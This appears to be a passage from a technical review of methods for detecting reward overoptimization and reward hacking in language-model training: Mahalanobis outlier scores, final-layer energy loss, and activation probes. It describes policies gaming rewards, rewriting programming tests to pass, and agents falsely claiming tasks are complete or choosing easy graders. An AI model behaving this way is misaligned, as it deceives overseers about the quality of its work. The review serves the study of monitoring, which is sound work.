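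Lee and colleagues also estimated a separate mean for each class of image, whereas MOP uses one mean for all SFT outputs. A single mean could describe the SFT outputs poorly if they form several groups. Suppose that half of them lie around −5 in some dimension and half around +5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26, so an output at 0 would have a distance of zero even though no SFT output lies near it. Refusals of harmful requests might form such a group, and a developer could estimate separate means for harmful and harmless prompts. For images, though, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a single distribution without classes works about as well as the version with classes.

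### From distances to the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

A squared distance of 36 is large in two dimensions but small in 128, because every dimension adds to the total. MOP therefore converts each distance into a probability. If the SFT outputs follow a multivariate normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $d$ independent standard normal variables.

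The procedure is as follows:

1. Encode the SFT outputs with InfoRM, and estimate their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Encode the policy's $N$ outputs, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $D_i^2$ of each.
3. Compute each output's p-value, $p_i = 1 - F_d(D_i^2)$, where $F_d$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.
4. Flag every output with a p-value below a threshold $\alpha$, such as 0.01, and report the share flagged:

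$$\mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_i < \alpha)$$

In two dimensions the p-value is $e^{-D^2/2}$. The point (3, 0) has a p-value of 0.32, so about a third of SFT outputs should lie at least as far out. The p-value of (0, 3) is about 0.000000015. A p-value threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a squared distance of 9.21, so the test flags only (0, 3). In 128 dimensions the average squared distance of an SFT output is 128, and the cutoff at the same threshold is about 168. In 256 dimensions the cutoff is about 312.

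A small p-value means that the output would be unusual for the SFT model. It is not the probability that the output is fine, and one minus the p-value is not the probability that the output is overoptimized. The word "probability" in MOP's name is a little misleading, because MOP is a proportion, and Miao and colleagues sometimes call it the Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion. Unlike CSI, MOP doesn't grow with the batch size. It also doesn't grow when outputs already past the cutoff move further away, so the median distance of the flagged outputs is worth reporting too.

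Adding dimensions makes the test less sensitive to a change in one of them. If every output moved by three standard deviations along a single latent dimension, a test of that dimension alone would flag about two thirds of them. MOP in 128 dimensions would flag only about 4%, because the shift adds 9 to the squared distance, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in the other 127. The shift would have to be a little over six standard deviations for MOP to flag half of the outputs. MOP is therefore better at detecting large shifts, or shifts in many dimensions at once, than at detecting a single flaw that is just starting to develop.

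Miao and colleagues computed MOP during training for four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, and for Llama2-7B on 15 datasets. With a standard reward model, MOP typically stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's comparisons of the policies' answers with the SFT model's offer some independent support, since the win rate of policies trained on the standard reward model fell markedly late in training. MOP was lowest for policies trained on InfoRM, with or without an added penalty on Mahalanobis distance. The low values under the penalty are weak evidence of better outputs, because that training directly reduces what MOP measures.

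### How many SFT outputs the estimate needs

The chi-squared cutoff assumes that the mean and covariance are known exactly. In practice they are estimated from a limited sample, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ exaggerates distances in directions where the sample happens to vary too little. If the SFT outputs are exactly normal, the correct distribution for a new output is a rescaled F distribution, which is wider than the chi-squared distribution. In 128 dimensions, the cutoff of 168 is intended to be exceeded by 1% of new SFT outputs. Under the rescaled F distribution, the following shares would exceed it.

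| SFT outputs used to estimate the mean and covariance | New SFT outputs above the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 4.6% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |

So with 1,000 SFT outputs, a MOP of 14% would not indicate any change in the policy. The cutoff has to be checked on fresh SFT outputs to reveal this problem, because the outputs used in the estimate have an average squared distance of almost exactly 128, whatever the sample size.

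If a developer uses InfoRM's means without the noise, dimensions that carry no information after the bottleneck hardly vary across SFT outputs, so a tiny shift in one of them can count as many standard deviations even if it has no effect on the reward. Leaving the noise on keeps their variance near 1 but makes the scores slightly different each time. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ has a similar effect without the randomness, although the chi-squared cutoff no longer applies exactly.

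### When the outputs aren't normal

The KL penalty in InfoRM's loss doesn't make the SFT outputs as a whole normally distributed. Their means can still form separate groups or have heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

Heavy tails are common in image models. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied why Mahalanobis distance works well for some classifiers and badly for others. With a threshold that let 95% of ordinary images pass, it missed 58.2% of unfamiliar images on one strong classifier and 31.3% on another that was slightly less accurate. In the classifier with more misses, the length of the feature vectors varied much more than it would under a normal distribution. The distance depended largely on that length, so images with short vectors passed as ordinary regardless of their source. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing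 the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models.

A reward model could have the same problem. If longer answers had longer latent vectors, for example, MOP would partly measure answer length, and very short bad outputs might escape it. Scaling the vectors to length 1 is easy to try, but it would also hide any movement of the policy's outputs directly away from the origin. A developer can check for heavy tails with a quantile–quantile plot, which Müller and Hein also use. For MOP, the developer would sort the squared distances of fresh SFT outputs and plot them against the values expected from the chi-squared distribution. Points near the diagonal support the cutoff, but if the points bend upward at the far end, the cutoff will flag too many ordinary outputs.

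### Two steps described in footnotes

Miao and colleagues mention two further steps only in footnotes, and both change what a p-value means. One, which they apply before computing distances, is a locality-preserving mapping that makes overoptimized outputs easier to distinguish. The footnote doesn't name the mapping or give the number of dimensions it produces.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation, because the covariance matrix changes along with the data. A mapping that makes outliers stand out more must therefore remove dimensions or be nonlinear. Removing dimensions could help, because a shift in one dimension counts for little among 128. The degrees of freedom must then match the new number of dimensions. If the mapping reduced the vectors to two dimensions, the cutoff would be 9.21, and a program that still used 168 would flag almost nothing.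 If the mapping is nonlinear, data that was normally distributed may no longer be so afterward.

Fitting the mapping once, to SFT outputs only, and applying it unchanged to all other outputs avoids two problems. If a developer instead fits it to SFT and policy outputs together, the positions of the SFT outputs depend on the policy being compared with them. The mapping might then widen a gap between the two sets, and the p-value would no longer measure how unusual an output is for the SFT model alone. The reference would also change as the policy changed, so MOP at step 600 would be hard to compare with MOP at step 700.

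The other step is to filter the SFT outputs. Miao and colleagues keep only those inside a high-probability ellipsoid (those with a small enough Mahalanobis distance), so that the remaining outputs are closer to normal. Without this filter, a few garbled SFT outputs can inflate the covariance so much that bad policy outputs no longer look unusual.

But the filter also removes ordinary variation. Suppose the SFT outputs follow a normal distribution exactly and the filter drops the outermost 5%. The estimated covariance shrinks, all distances grow, and the share of new SFT outputs past the cutoff rises from 1% to about 2.1% in two dimensions, or 1.4% in 128. With heavy tails the effect can be much larger, because the filter discards the ordinary outputs that a normal distribution fails to describe. The p-value then measures the policy's unfiltered outputs against filtered SFT outputs.

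Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. R-universe's *CerioliOutlierDetection* package, for example, implements outlier tests from 2005 and 2010 that estimate the covariance in a way that resists outliers, including a method designed for finite samples. For MOP there is also a simpler remedy that doesn't require normality. The developer sets aside some SFT outputs, leaves them unfiltered, and puts them through the same encoding, mapping and distance calculation as the policy's outputs. If $k$ of $m$ such outputs lie at least as far out as a given policy output, its p-value is

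$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

This method needs at least 100 reserved outputs to produce a p-value below 0.01. Several thousand would be better, because with 1,000 the 0.01 cutoff depends on only about the ten most distant outputs. The method corrects for heavy tails, the filter and errors in the covariance together, provided that the reserved outputs answer the same kinds of prompts as the policy's outputs.

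### What the scores cost during training

Once InfoRM has encoded an output, computing its Mahalanobis distance takes little compute. The developer estimates the SFT mean and covariance once and stores them, so each new distance takes on the order of $k^2$ multiplications for $k$ latent dimensions, which is 16,384 for 128 dimensions and 65,536 for 256. Miao and colleagues compare this with the KL penalty, whose operation count they put at the size of the vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. By that count, the distance may not take less compute at 256 dimensions, although the KL penalty applies to every token and the distance only once per answer. Both take far less compute than running a 7-billion-parameter model over an answer of a few hundred tokens, which requires trillions of operations. The $k^2$ figure leaves out the locality-preserving mapping, which could add a lot of computation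 if the developer refits it at every check.

CSI has to cluster the policy's outputs again each time it is computed. A simple implementation compares every pair, or about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 outputs and 5 billion for 100,000. According to scikit-learn's documentation, memory use also grows with the average number of neighbors within the radius. Neither the number of comparisons nor the memory use is a serious obstacle for the batches of about 1,000 outputs needed for monitoring.

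Encoding and generation take more compute than calculating MOP itself. If the policy trains against InfoRM, InfoRM already encodes every output, so MOP adds almost no compute. If the policy trains against another reward model, InfoRM must also encode every monitored output, which roughly doubles the compute needed to score those outputs when the two models are the same size.

A developer can compute MOP on the training outputs, but the prompts change from batch to batch, which will cause some of the movement in the score. A fixed set of test prompts avoids this but requires the policy to write extra answers. Miao and colleagues trained with batches of 64, so 50 steps produce 3,200 answers, and checking 1,000 test prompts every 50 steps would add about 31% more. Checking every 100 steps would halve the number of extra answers, but a jump like the one between steps 600 and 700 could then go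 unnoticed for up to 100 steps.

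## Measuring changes in the policy's final layer

CSI and MOP both need InfoRM to encode every output. Energy loss is calculated from hidden states that the policy already computes as it generates text. It measures how much the hidden state shrinks through the final layer. In 2025, Miao and colleagues presented measurements and a mathematical proof linking energy loss to overoptimization. The proof has serious errors, so only the measurements support the link.

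### Computing energy loss for an answer

For one token, let $h_\ell^{\text{in}}$ be the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{\text{out}}$ the one that leaves it. The energy loss of the layer is

$$\Delta E_\ell = \lVert h_\ell^{\text{in}} \rVert_1 - \lVert h_\ell^{\text{out}} \rVert_1$$

where the $L_1$ norm $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. ("Energy" is just a name for this sum and has nothing to do with electricity.) The energy loss of a whole answer is the average over its tokens. Here is a three-token answer from a toy model whose hidden states have four entries:

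| Token | Input state | Input norm | Output state | Output norm | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1, 2, −2) | 8 | (2, −1, 1, −1) | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −4, 2, 1) | 8 | (1, −2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (2, 2, −1, 1) | 6 | (3, 2, −1, 1) | 7 | −1 |

The average is 2. If the SFT model's answer to the same prompt has an energy loss of 0.5, the increase is 1.5. Real hidden states in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters typically have 4,096 entries, so the calculation takes roughly 8,000 additions per token, which is negligible compared with running the model.

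A layer adds a vector to its input instead of replacing it. For the first token in the table, that vector is (−1, 0, −1, 1). Energy loss is positive when these additions cancel more of the incoming state than they contribute.

Energy loss uses the final layer's output state before the model normalizes it and turns it into word probabilities, but some software returns the state after normalization. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) writes out the normalization step for the standard architecture. The usual normalization in these models sets the root mean square of the entries to a fixed value. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same root mean square, but their $L_1$ norms are 4 and 2, so the $L_1$ norm of a normalized state mostly shows how evenly the values are spread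 across the entries.

Normalization also allows the final state to shrink without changing what the policy writes. For example, halving every entry would leave the word probabilities practically the same.

Averaging energy loss over a whole answer can hide a bad ending. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, a user asks what type of soil suits a cactus. The trained policy covers drainage, nutrients and acidity sensibly, then wishes the user luck and starts explaining how to move a succulent outdoors. If the first 200 tokens of such an answer had an average energy loss of 10 and the last 100 had 16, the overall average would be only 12. Averaging every 50 tokens separately would show where the rise begins.

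### Energy loss during training

Miao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with PPO on dialogue and summarization. They trained the reward models for dialogue on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and those for summarization on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The energy loss of the final layer rose gradually during training in all four models on both tasks. Like a rising proxy reward, this rise alone doesn't show when training has gone too far.

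Comparing individual outputs is more useful. Miao and colleagues plotted the energy loss of answers from the SFT model, normal answers from the trained policy, and overoptimized answers from the same policy. Normal answers from the trained policy generally had a higher energy loss than SFT answers, and overoptimized answers had a higher loss still. The pattern appeared in all four models on AlpacaFarm instructions, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and Reddit posts. Since the normal and overoptimized answers come from the same trained policy, a general effect of training can't fully explain the gap between them.

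Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify overoptimized answers in the dialogue experiments. For the Reddit summaries, they found it hard to describe overoptimization to GPT-4 precisely enough, so they used InfoRM's latent space instead. The summarization plots therefore show agreement between two internal signals from the same research group, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an outside judge.

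Miao and colleagues define the phenomenon as an "excessive" increase in energy loss but give no threshold. A cutoff based on SFT answers alone would be too low, because normal answers from the trained policy also have higher energy loss. When the researchers penalized changes in energy loss during training, GPT-4 found far fewer overoptimized answers. This is some evidence of a link between energy loss and overoptimization, though a penalty that simply limited how much the policy changed might have had a similar effect.

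### Why the final layer stands out

Miao and colleagues also measured energy loss in every layer of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, before and after reinforcement learning, on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Energy loss increased most clearly and consistently in the final layer. It sometimes increased in earlier layers too, but the pattern varied between models and datasets. Miao and colleagues suggest that the final layer contains richer information about meaning because it is closest to the output.

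The difference between the final layer and earlier ones has a simpler explanation. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a change in an intermediate state affects the energy loss of two layers in opposite directions. If the output norm of layer 20 falls by 10, the energy loss of layer 20 rises by 10 and that of layer 21 falls by 10. The final output has no layer after it, so a fall in its norm affects only the final layer's energy loss. The paper also reports that most of the increase in the final layer comes from a smaller output norm rather than a larger input norm, so the comparison across layers and the smaller output norm are largely the same finding.

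This suggests that a developer could track just the $L_1$ norm of the final output state, though also tracking the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) would help. If both norms fall by the same proportion, the state may only have become smaller, which normalization undoes. If the $L_1$ norm falls by a larger proportion, the state has become concentrated in fewer dimensions, which could affect the policy's choice of words.

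Hidden states also tend to grow with depth as each layer adds to them, so the same relative change is larger in absolute terms near the end. Dividing each layer's energy loss by its input norm would show how much of the final layer's prominence is due to this growth.

### The proposed link with the prompt

The chinchilla refusal would fit almost any question equally well. Miao and colleagues argue that this is typical: overoptimized answers follow patterns that the reward model favors and depend less on the prompt. They express this dependence as the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the prompt $X$ and the answer $Y$, and state that for any layer

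$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell(X) + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is a positive constant and the offset $\alpha_\ell$ is the mean output norm minus the mean input norm:

$$\alpha_\ell = \mathbb{E}\lVert H_\ell^{\text{out}} \rVert_1 - \mathbb{E}\lVert H_\ell^{\text{in}} \rVert_1$$

They infer that while energy loss is below the threshold $-\alpha_\ell$, increasing it brings the squared term closer to zero and lowers the upper bound on mutual information.

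But by this definition, $-\alpha_\ell$ is the mean energy loss. If both expectations are over the same prompts and the same policy, the squared term is the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell - \mathbb{E}[\Delta E_\ell])^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta E_\ell)$$

The ceiling depends on the variance of energy loss across prompts, not on its average. Suppose that energy loss on three prompts is 10, 12 and 14 before training and 20, 22 and 24 afterwards. The variance is 2.67 both times, so the ceiling stays the same even though average energy loss has nearly doubled.

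The argument still fails if the offset is kept fixed at its value for the SFT model. The deviations from the old mean of 12 are then 8, 10 and 12, and their average square is 102.7. The ceiling rises with energy loss, which is the opposite of the intended conclusion.

The threshold is also a problem for individual outputs. It is the mean energy loss, so an answer with unusually high energy loss is above it, where a further increase raises the ceiling. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect above the threshold is an open question. Most of the outputs that a detector based on high energy loss would flag are in this range.

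Even if the upper bound were valid, it could fall without the mutual information falling. If an answer carries 3 bits of information about the prompt and the bound drops from 10 bits to 8, the answer can still carry 3 bits.

### Errors in the proof

The inequality doesn't hold in general. A counterexample has two equally likely prompts, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The final layer turns the input state (2, 0) into (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 2) into (0, 1) for the other. The answer identifies the prompt, so the mutual information is one bit, or 0.69 in the formula's natural-log units. Energy loss is 1 for both prompts, so its variance is zero and only the constant $\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$ remains. For $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 0.23, which is less than 0.69, so the inequality fails. For $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.92, and the inequality holds only because the constant is large enough, not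 because of energy loss.

The proof in Miao and colleagues' appendix has three errors. It starts from the fact that a layer is deterministic, so each input state has exactly one output state. For continuous states, the output's conditional density is then an infinitely tall spike, but the proof replaces it with 1, as if it were a probability and could never exceed 1. This error can be repaired, because computers store hidden states with finite precision, and the probabilities of discrete states never exceed 1.

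The next error is more serious. The proof needs a probability distribution over whole hidden states, but Miao and colleagues use a normal curve for a single number, the state's norm, and assign the curve's value at that norm to every state that has it. Huge numbers of states share the same norm, so the values don't add up to 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the counterexample have equal norms but still distinguish "yes" from "no", so a state's direction can carry information that its norm doesn't.

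Finally, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions, to replace the mean input norm with the input norm of each prompt. With the offset as defined, this amounts to assuming that the variance of the output norm is at most the variance of energy loss. The assumption fails whenever input and output norms rise and fall closely together, as they may well do when a layer only adds to its input. For example, if the input norms on three prompts are 8, 10 and 12 and the output norms are 5, 7 and 9, the output norm has a variance of 2.67, but energy loss is always 3, so its variance is zero.

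Miao and colleagues give a second theorem that replaces energy loss with the mean square of the final output norm. This seems to fit their finding about the smaller output norm better, and it avoids the faulty use of Jensen's inequality. However, the proof first derives a bound using the variance of the output norm, then loosens it by replacing the variance with the larger mean square. The average norm enters the bound only at that last step. The theorem also relies on the same normal distribution over norms. And since normalization removes the scale of the final state, dividing that state by 100 would shrink the mean square 10,000-fold while barely changing the answers or the information in them.

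Parts of the argument are correct. An answer can't contain more information about the prompt than the hidden states, across all tokens, from which the model computes it. The variance formula is also a correct upper bound on the differential entropy of the energy loss, which is a single number. But neither statement connects a high energy loss to an answer that ignores the prompt. A hidden state with smaller values could carry less information if noise of a fixed size obscured it, but floating-point rounding errors mostly shrink in proportion to the values.

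### The claim about entropy

Miao and colleagues derive a similar bound on the entropy of the answers, $\mathcal{H}(Y)$, and use it to interpret their energy-loss penalty as a way of keeping the policy's output varied. The derivation assumes that the prompt fully determines the answer, but in their experiments the policy samples answers at a temperature of 0.8, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers.

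In general $\mathcal{H}(Y) = I(X;Y) + \mathcal{H}(Y \mid X)$, where $\mathcal{H}(Y \mid X)$ is the variety among answers to a single prompt. An upper bound on mutual information therefore does not bound entropy. Miao and colleagues' derivation sets $\mathcal{H}(Y \mid X)$ to zero, but entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the established method to which they compare theirs, encourages this variety. The bound on entropy also inherits all the problems of the bound on mutual information. Energy loss and entropy may still be related in practice, but showing this would require measurements.

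### Perplexity with and without the prompt

Miao and colleagues also tested the link with the prompt directly, using contextual dependency strength, a measure from a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues on long texts. It compares how predictable an answer is with and without its prompt:

$$\text{dependency strength} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

Perplexity (PPL) is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If including the prompt lowers an answer's perplexity from 20 to 8, the answer's dependency strength is 0.6. A stock refusal's perplexity might fall only from 5 to 4, which gives a strength of 0.2.

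In dialogue, across three models, answers with an excessive increase in energy loss had lower dependency strength. This supports the idea better than the theorem does, because it compares two measured quantities and doesn't rely on the bound. However, it is still a correlation, and both quantities could change because the policy has adopted a new style.

Length also affects the measure. Dependency strength equals $1 - e^{-g/T}$, where $g$ is the total gain in log-probability from seeing the prompt and $T$ is the number of tokens. With a total gain of 50, an answer of 100 tokens has a strength of 0.39 and an answer of 400 tokens has 0.12. A long answer may get a low score even if it uses the prompt just as much in total, because its later sentences are often predictable from its earlier ones even without the prompt.

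This explanation is harder to apply to summarization. Miao and colleagues show an overoptimized summary that copies whole sentences from a post about a breakup. Copied text is much easier to predict with the post than without it, so its dependency strength should be high. Yet they report excessive energy loss for overoptimized summaries too. If copying is common among those summaries, energy loss must reflect something other than a weaker connection with the prompt.

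### Ordinary causes of the same shift

Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy more confident in its next token, and the norm of the final state may vary with that confidence. A policy that has improved could then show a higher energy loss simply because it is more confident. Comparing overoptimized and normal answers at tokens with similar entropy would test whether confidence explains the higher loss.

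A change in style, such as a switch to numbered lists, could also move the average without making the answers worse, because hidden states at punctuation, list numbers and polite stock phrases may have different norms from those at content words. Averaging over tokens removes the direct effect of length, but longer answers will still have a higher average if energy loss tends to be higher late in an answer. A developer can compare just the first 100 tokens of each answer, although this would miss a bad ending like the one in the cactus answer.

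Energy loss can change because the policy's weights have changed or because the text has. Running both the SFT model and the trained policy on both sets of answers separates the two effects. For example, the SFT model might have an energy loss of 10 on its own answers and 13 on the policy's, while the policy has 11 on the SFT model's answers and 14 on its own. The text then accounts for 3 of the 4 points of increase and the weights for 1. If the SFT model's energy loss separates normal from overoptimized answers as well as the policy's does, the signal comes from the text, and detecting it doesn't require the trained policy's activations.

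Zhang and colleagues show how much a policy's internals can change when nothing has gone wrong. They tested four pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, each pair being a model before and after further training. They kept only problems that both models in a pair solved, required answers of similar length, and analyzed only the opening part of each answer. The researchers then estimated how much removing each connection between the network's components would change the model's loss, and called the average size of this change "activation intensity". After a Mistral-7B model was trained with PPO, its intensity on the MATH problems was about 13% higher, measured over the first half of a typical answer.

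Activation intensity also mostly rose under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. It didn't rise consistently under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Activation intensity differs from the norm of the final state, so a rise in one doesn't contradict a fall in the other.

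### Replications and other statistics

No other group appears to have published a replication of the energy loss result by December 2026, although models from before and after training are publicly available. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls energy loss a "reliable, lightweight signal" and repeats the mutual information explanation, but adds no new test. The signal is lightweight, but histograms from one group are not enough evidence to call it reliable.

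In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of answers. Two preferred answers, or two rejected ones, had more similar states than a preferred and a rejected answer did, and this gap widened in deeper layers. Answers with more similar states also tended to have more similar reward scores. To improve the reward model, they gave it the policy's last-layer states as an extra input. These results suggest that the final layer contains information about answer quality, but they concern the similarity between whole vectors, which a single norm can't capture.

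*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues, identifies an excessive spread of hidden-state norms in the reward model as the main source of overoptimization. This doesn't confirm the energy loss result, because it concerns the reward model rather than the policy, and the spread of the norms rather than their average. It does give developers a reason to record the variance of the norms alongside the mean.

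A more specific statistic measures how far an activation lies along one chosen direction. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applies this to programming tasks in which a policy can earn the reward by rewriting the tests instead of solving the problem. During GRPO training, attempts that rewrote the tests scored systematically higher along a direction associated with reward hacking. Energy loss needs no such direction because it adds up all the entries of a state regardless of their meaning. A measure tied to one direction should be less sensitive to harmless changes in style or length, but it may miss overoptimization that shows up along a different direction.

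## Training classifiers on the policy's activations during generation

A supervised classifier learns from examples of bad outputs, which MOP and energy loss don't need. A developer collects answers that game the reward and answers that don't, records the policy's activations for both, and trains a small model, often called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe can score a new answer token by token as the policy generates it. Most studies of this method cover reward gaming broadly, including cheating on a programming test as well as exploiting a learned reward model.

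Patrick Wilhelm, Thorsten Wittkopp and Odej Kao tested the idea on three language models in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, published in March 2026. Their classifier's outputs largely matched GPT-4o's judgments of which answers gamed the reward. But the training labels recorded which of two fine-tuned models had written each answer, regardless of whether that answer gamed the reward.

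### Two adapters and their training data

The examples of gaming came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Mia Taylor and colleagues released in 2025. It pairs gaming answers with clean ones on language and coding tasks, according to *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines it with ten other sources. In one case from the benchmark, a recommendation letter is graded partly on its number of positive words, and the gaming answer uses many superlatives instead of giving evidence.

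Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. For each model, they trained a control adapter on Stanford Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks. They also trained four adapters per model on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data, and did not use these four to train the classifier.

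The main text describes ordinary fine-tuning on these datasets, while the appendix names GRPO as the algorithm but doesn't describe a reward. Either way, the researchers chose data that teaches gaming, so the policy didn't have to discover a loophole by itself.

### From single tokens to a whole answer

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Record the hidden state after each of the last four layers for every token. (Papers on this subject call it the residual stream, because each layer adds to it.)
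2. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder on the pooled hidden states of the control and hack adapters. It re-expresses a hidden state as 8,000 features, only a few of which are active at once.
3. Standardize the features and compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to predict whether a token's activations came from the hack adapter or the control adapter.
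5. Average the probabilities over all tokens and the four layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

In symbols, with $z_{t,\ell}$ for the compressed features of token $t$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sigma\big(w_\ell^\top z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tokens. When the policy reasons before it answers, $\mathcal{T}$ covers only the reasoning. The autoencoders, the classifiers and the evaluation each used separate data, and both adapters answered the same test prompts.

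### Agreement with GPT-4o

GPT-4o labeled each answer, shown with its prompt, as gaming the evaluation or not. The table compares the classifier's flags with these labels for answers written without explicit reasoning.

| Share of gaming data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
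| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

*F1 score, with GPT-4o's judgment as the truth.*

F1 combines missed cases and false positives in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the gaming answers that the classifier flags, $FP$ the honest answers it flags, and $FN$ the gaming answers it misses. The formula leaves out the honest answers that the classifier correctly doesn't flag, so a classifier that flags everything can score well if most answers are gaming. If GPT-4o judged 82% of the answers from Falcon's hack adapter to be gaming, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.90, about the figure in the table. The scores at 5% and 10% would be stronger evidence if gaming was rare there, since flagging everything would then score badly. The paper gives neither a false positive rate nor the share of answers that GPT-4o judged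 to be gaming, so we can't tell from the table whether the classifier does better than flagging everything.

The perfect F1 scores for the control adapters are also hard to interpret. If neither the classifier nor GPT-4o flagged anything, F1 is zero divided by zero, so the researchers must have set it to 1 by convention or computed it for the honest answers instead.

### When the score rises within an answer

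Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao also asked the models to reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens before answering, and averaged the classifier's probabilities over each block of 64 tokens. Llama's average probability was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late for adapters trained on 5% or 10% gaming data, and was more even for adapters trained on higher percentages. Each model's pattern was similar at all four lengths.

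A rule that stopped generation after a suspicious first block might therefore work for Llama but miss much of what happens in Qwen. However, the curves show average scores, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the scores on a partial answer predict GPT-4o's verdict on the complete one. Reasoning before answering, rather than answering directly, also raised the scores of the Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5% or 10% gaming data, while the control adapters' scores stayed low.

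### The behavior or the adapter

Every token from the hack adapter was labeled "hack", including tokens in good answers. The two adapters differ in much more than gaming. They were trained on different prompts, topics and formats, and a classifier can use any of these differences to tell them apart. Giving both adapters the same test prompts removes differences in the questions, but the adapters still differ in style and weights.

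Four controls would help to separate the explanations:

- Train the control adapter on clean answers from School of Reward Hacks itself. Suitable data exists: *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reuses a control dataset from Taylor and colleagues.
- Compare gaming and honest answers from a single mixed adapter. The weights are then the same for both, so they can't explain a difference in score.
- Run the same honest answer through both adapters. A much higher score under the hack adapter would mean that the classifier responds to the weights.
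- Train a classifier on the text alone. If it does as well, the activations add little.

The March paper ran none of these in full. Its comparison with GPT-4o includes mixed adapters, but the F1 scores don't show how well the classifier ranked gaming answers above honest ones within each adapter. The classifier's average score rose with the share of gaming data, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama and less steadily for Qwen. But a classifier that recognizes adapters would probably give the same result, because more gaming data makes a mixed adapter more like the hack adapter.

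Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used a text control to show that features separating high-reward from low-reward reasoning attempts mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 attempts of each kind, and selected features separated the two groups cleanly. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies also separated them, with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. (AUC is the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Length, a properly closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer were enough for an AUC of 0.70. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the two groups.

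Better evidence on the March classifier comes from a follow-up by two of its creators. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied it to agents in a text game of household tasks. They added actions that exploit the scoring, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. These are the results for Qwen:

| Share of gaming data | Average classifier score | Steps with an exploit |
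|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% (hack) | 0.966 | 1.9% |

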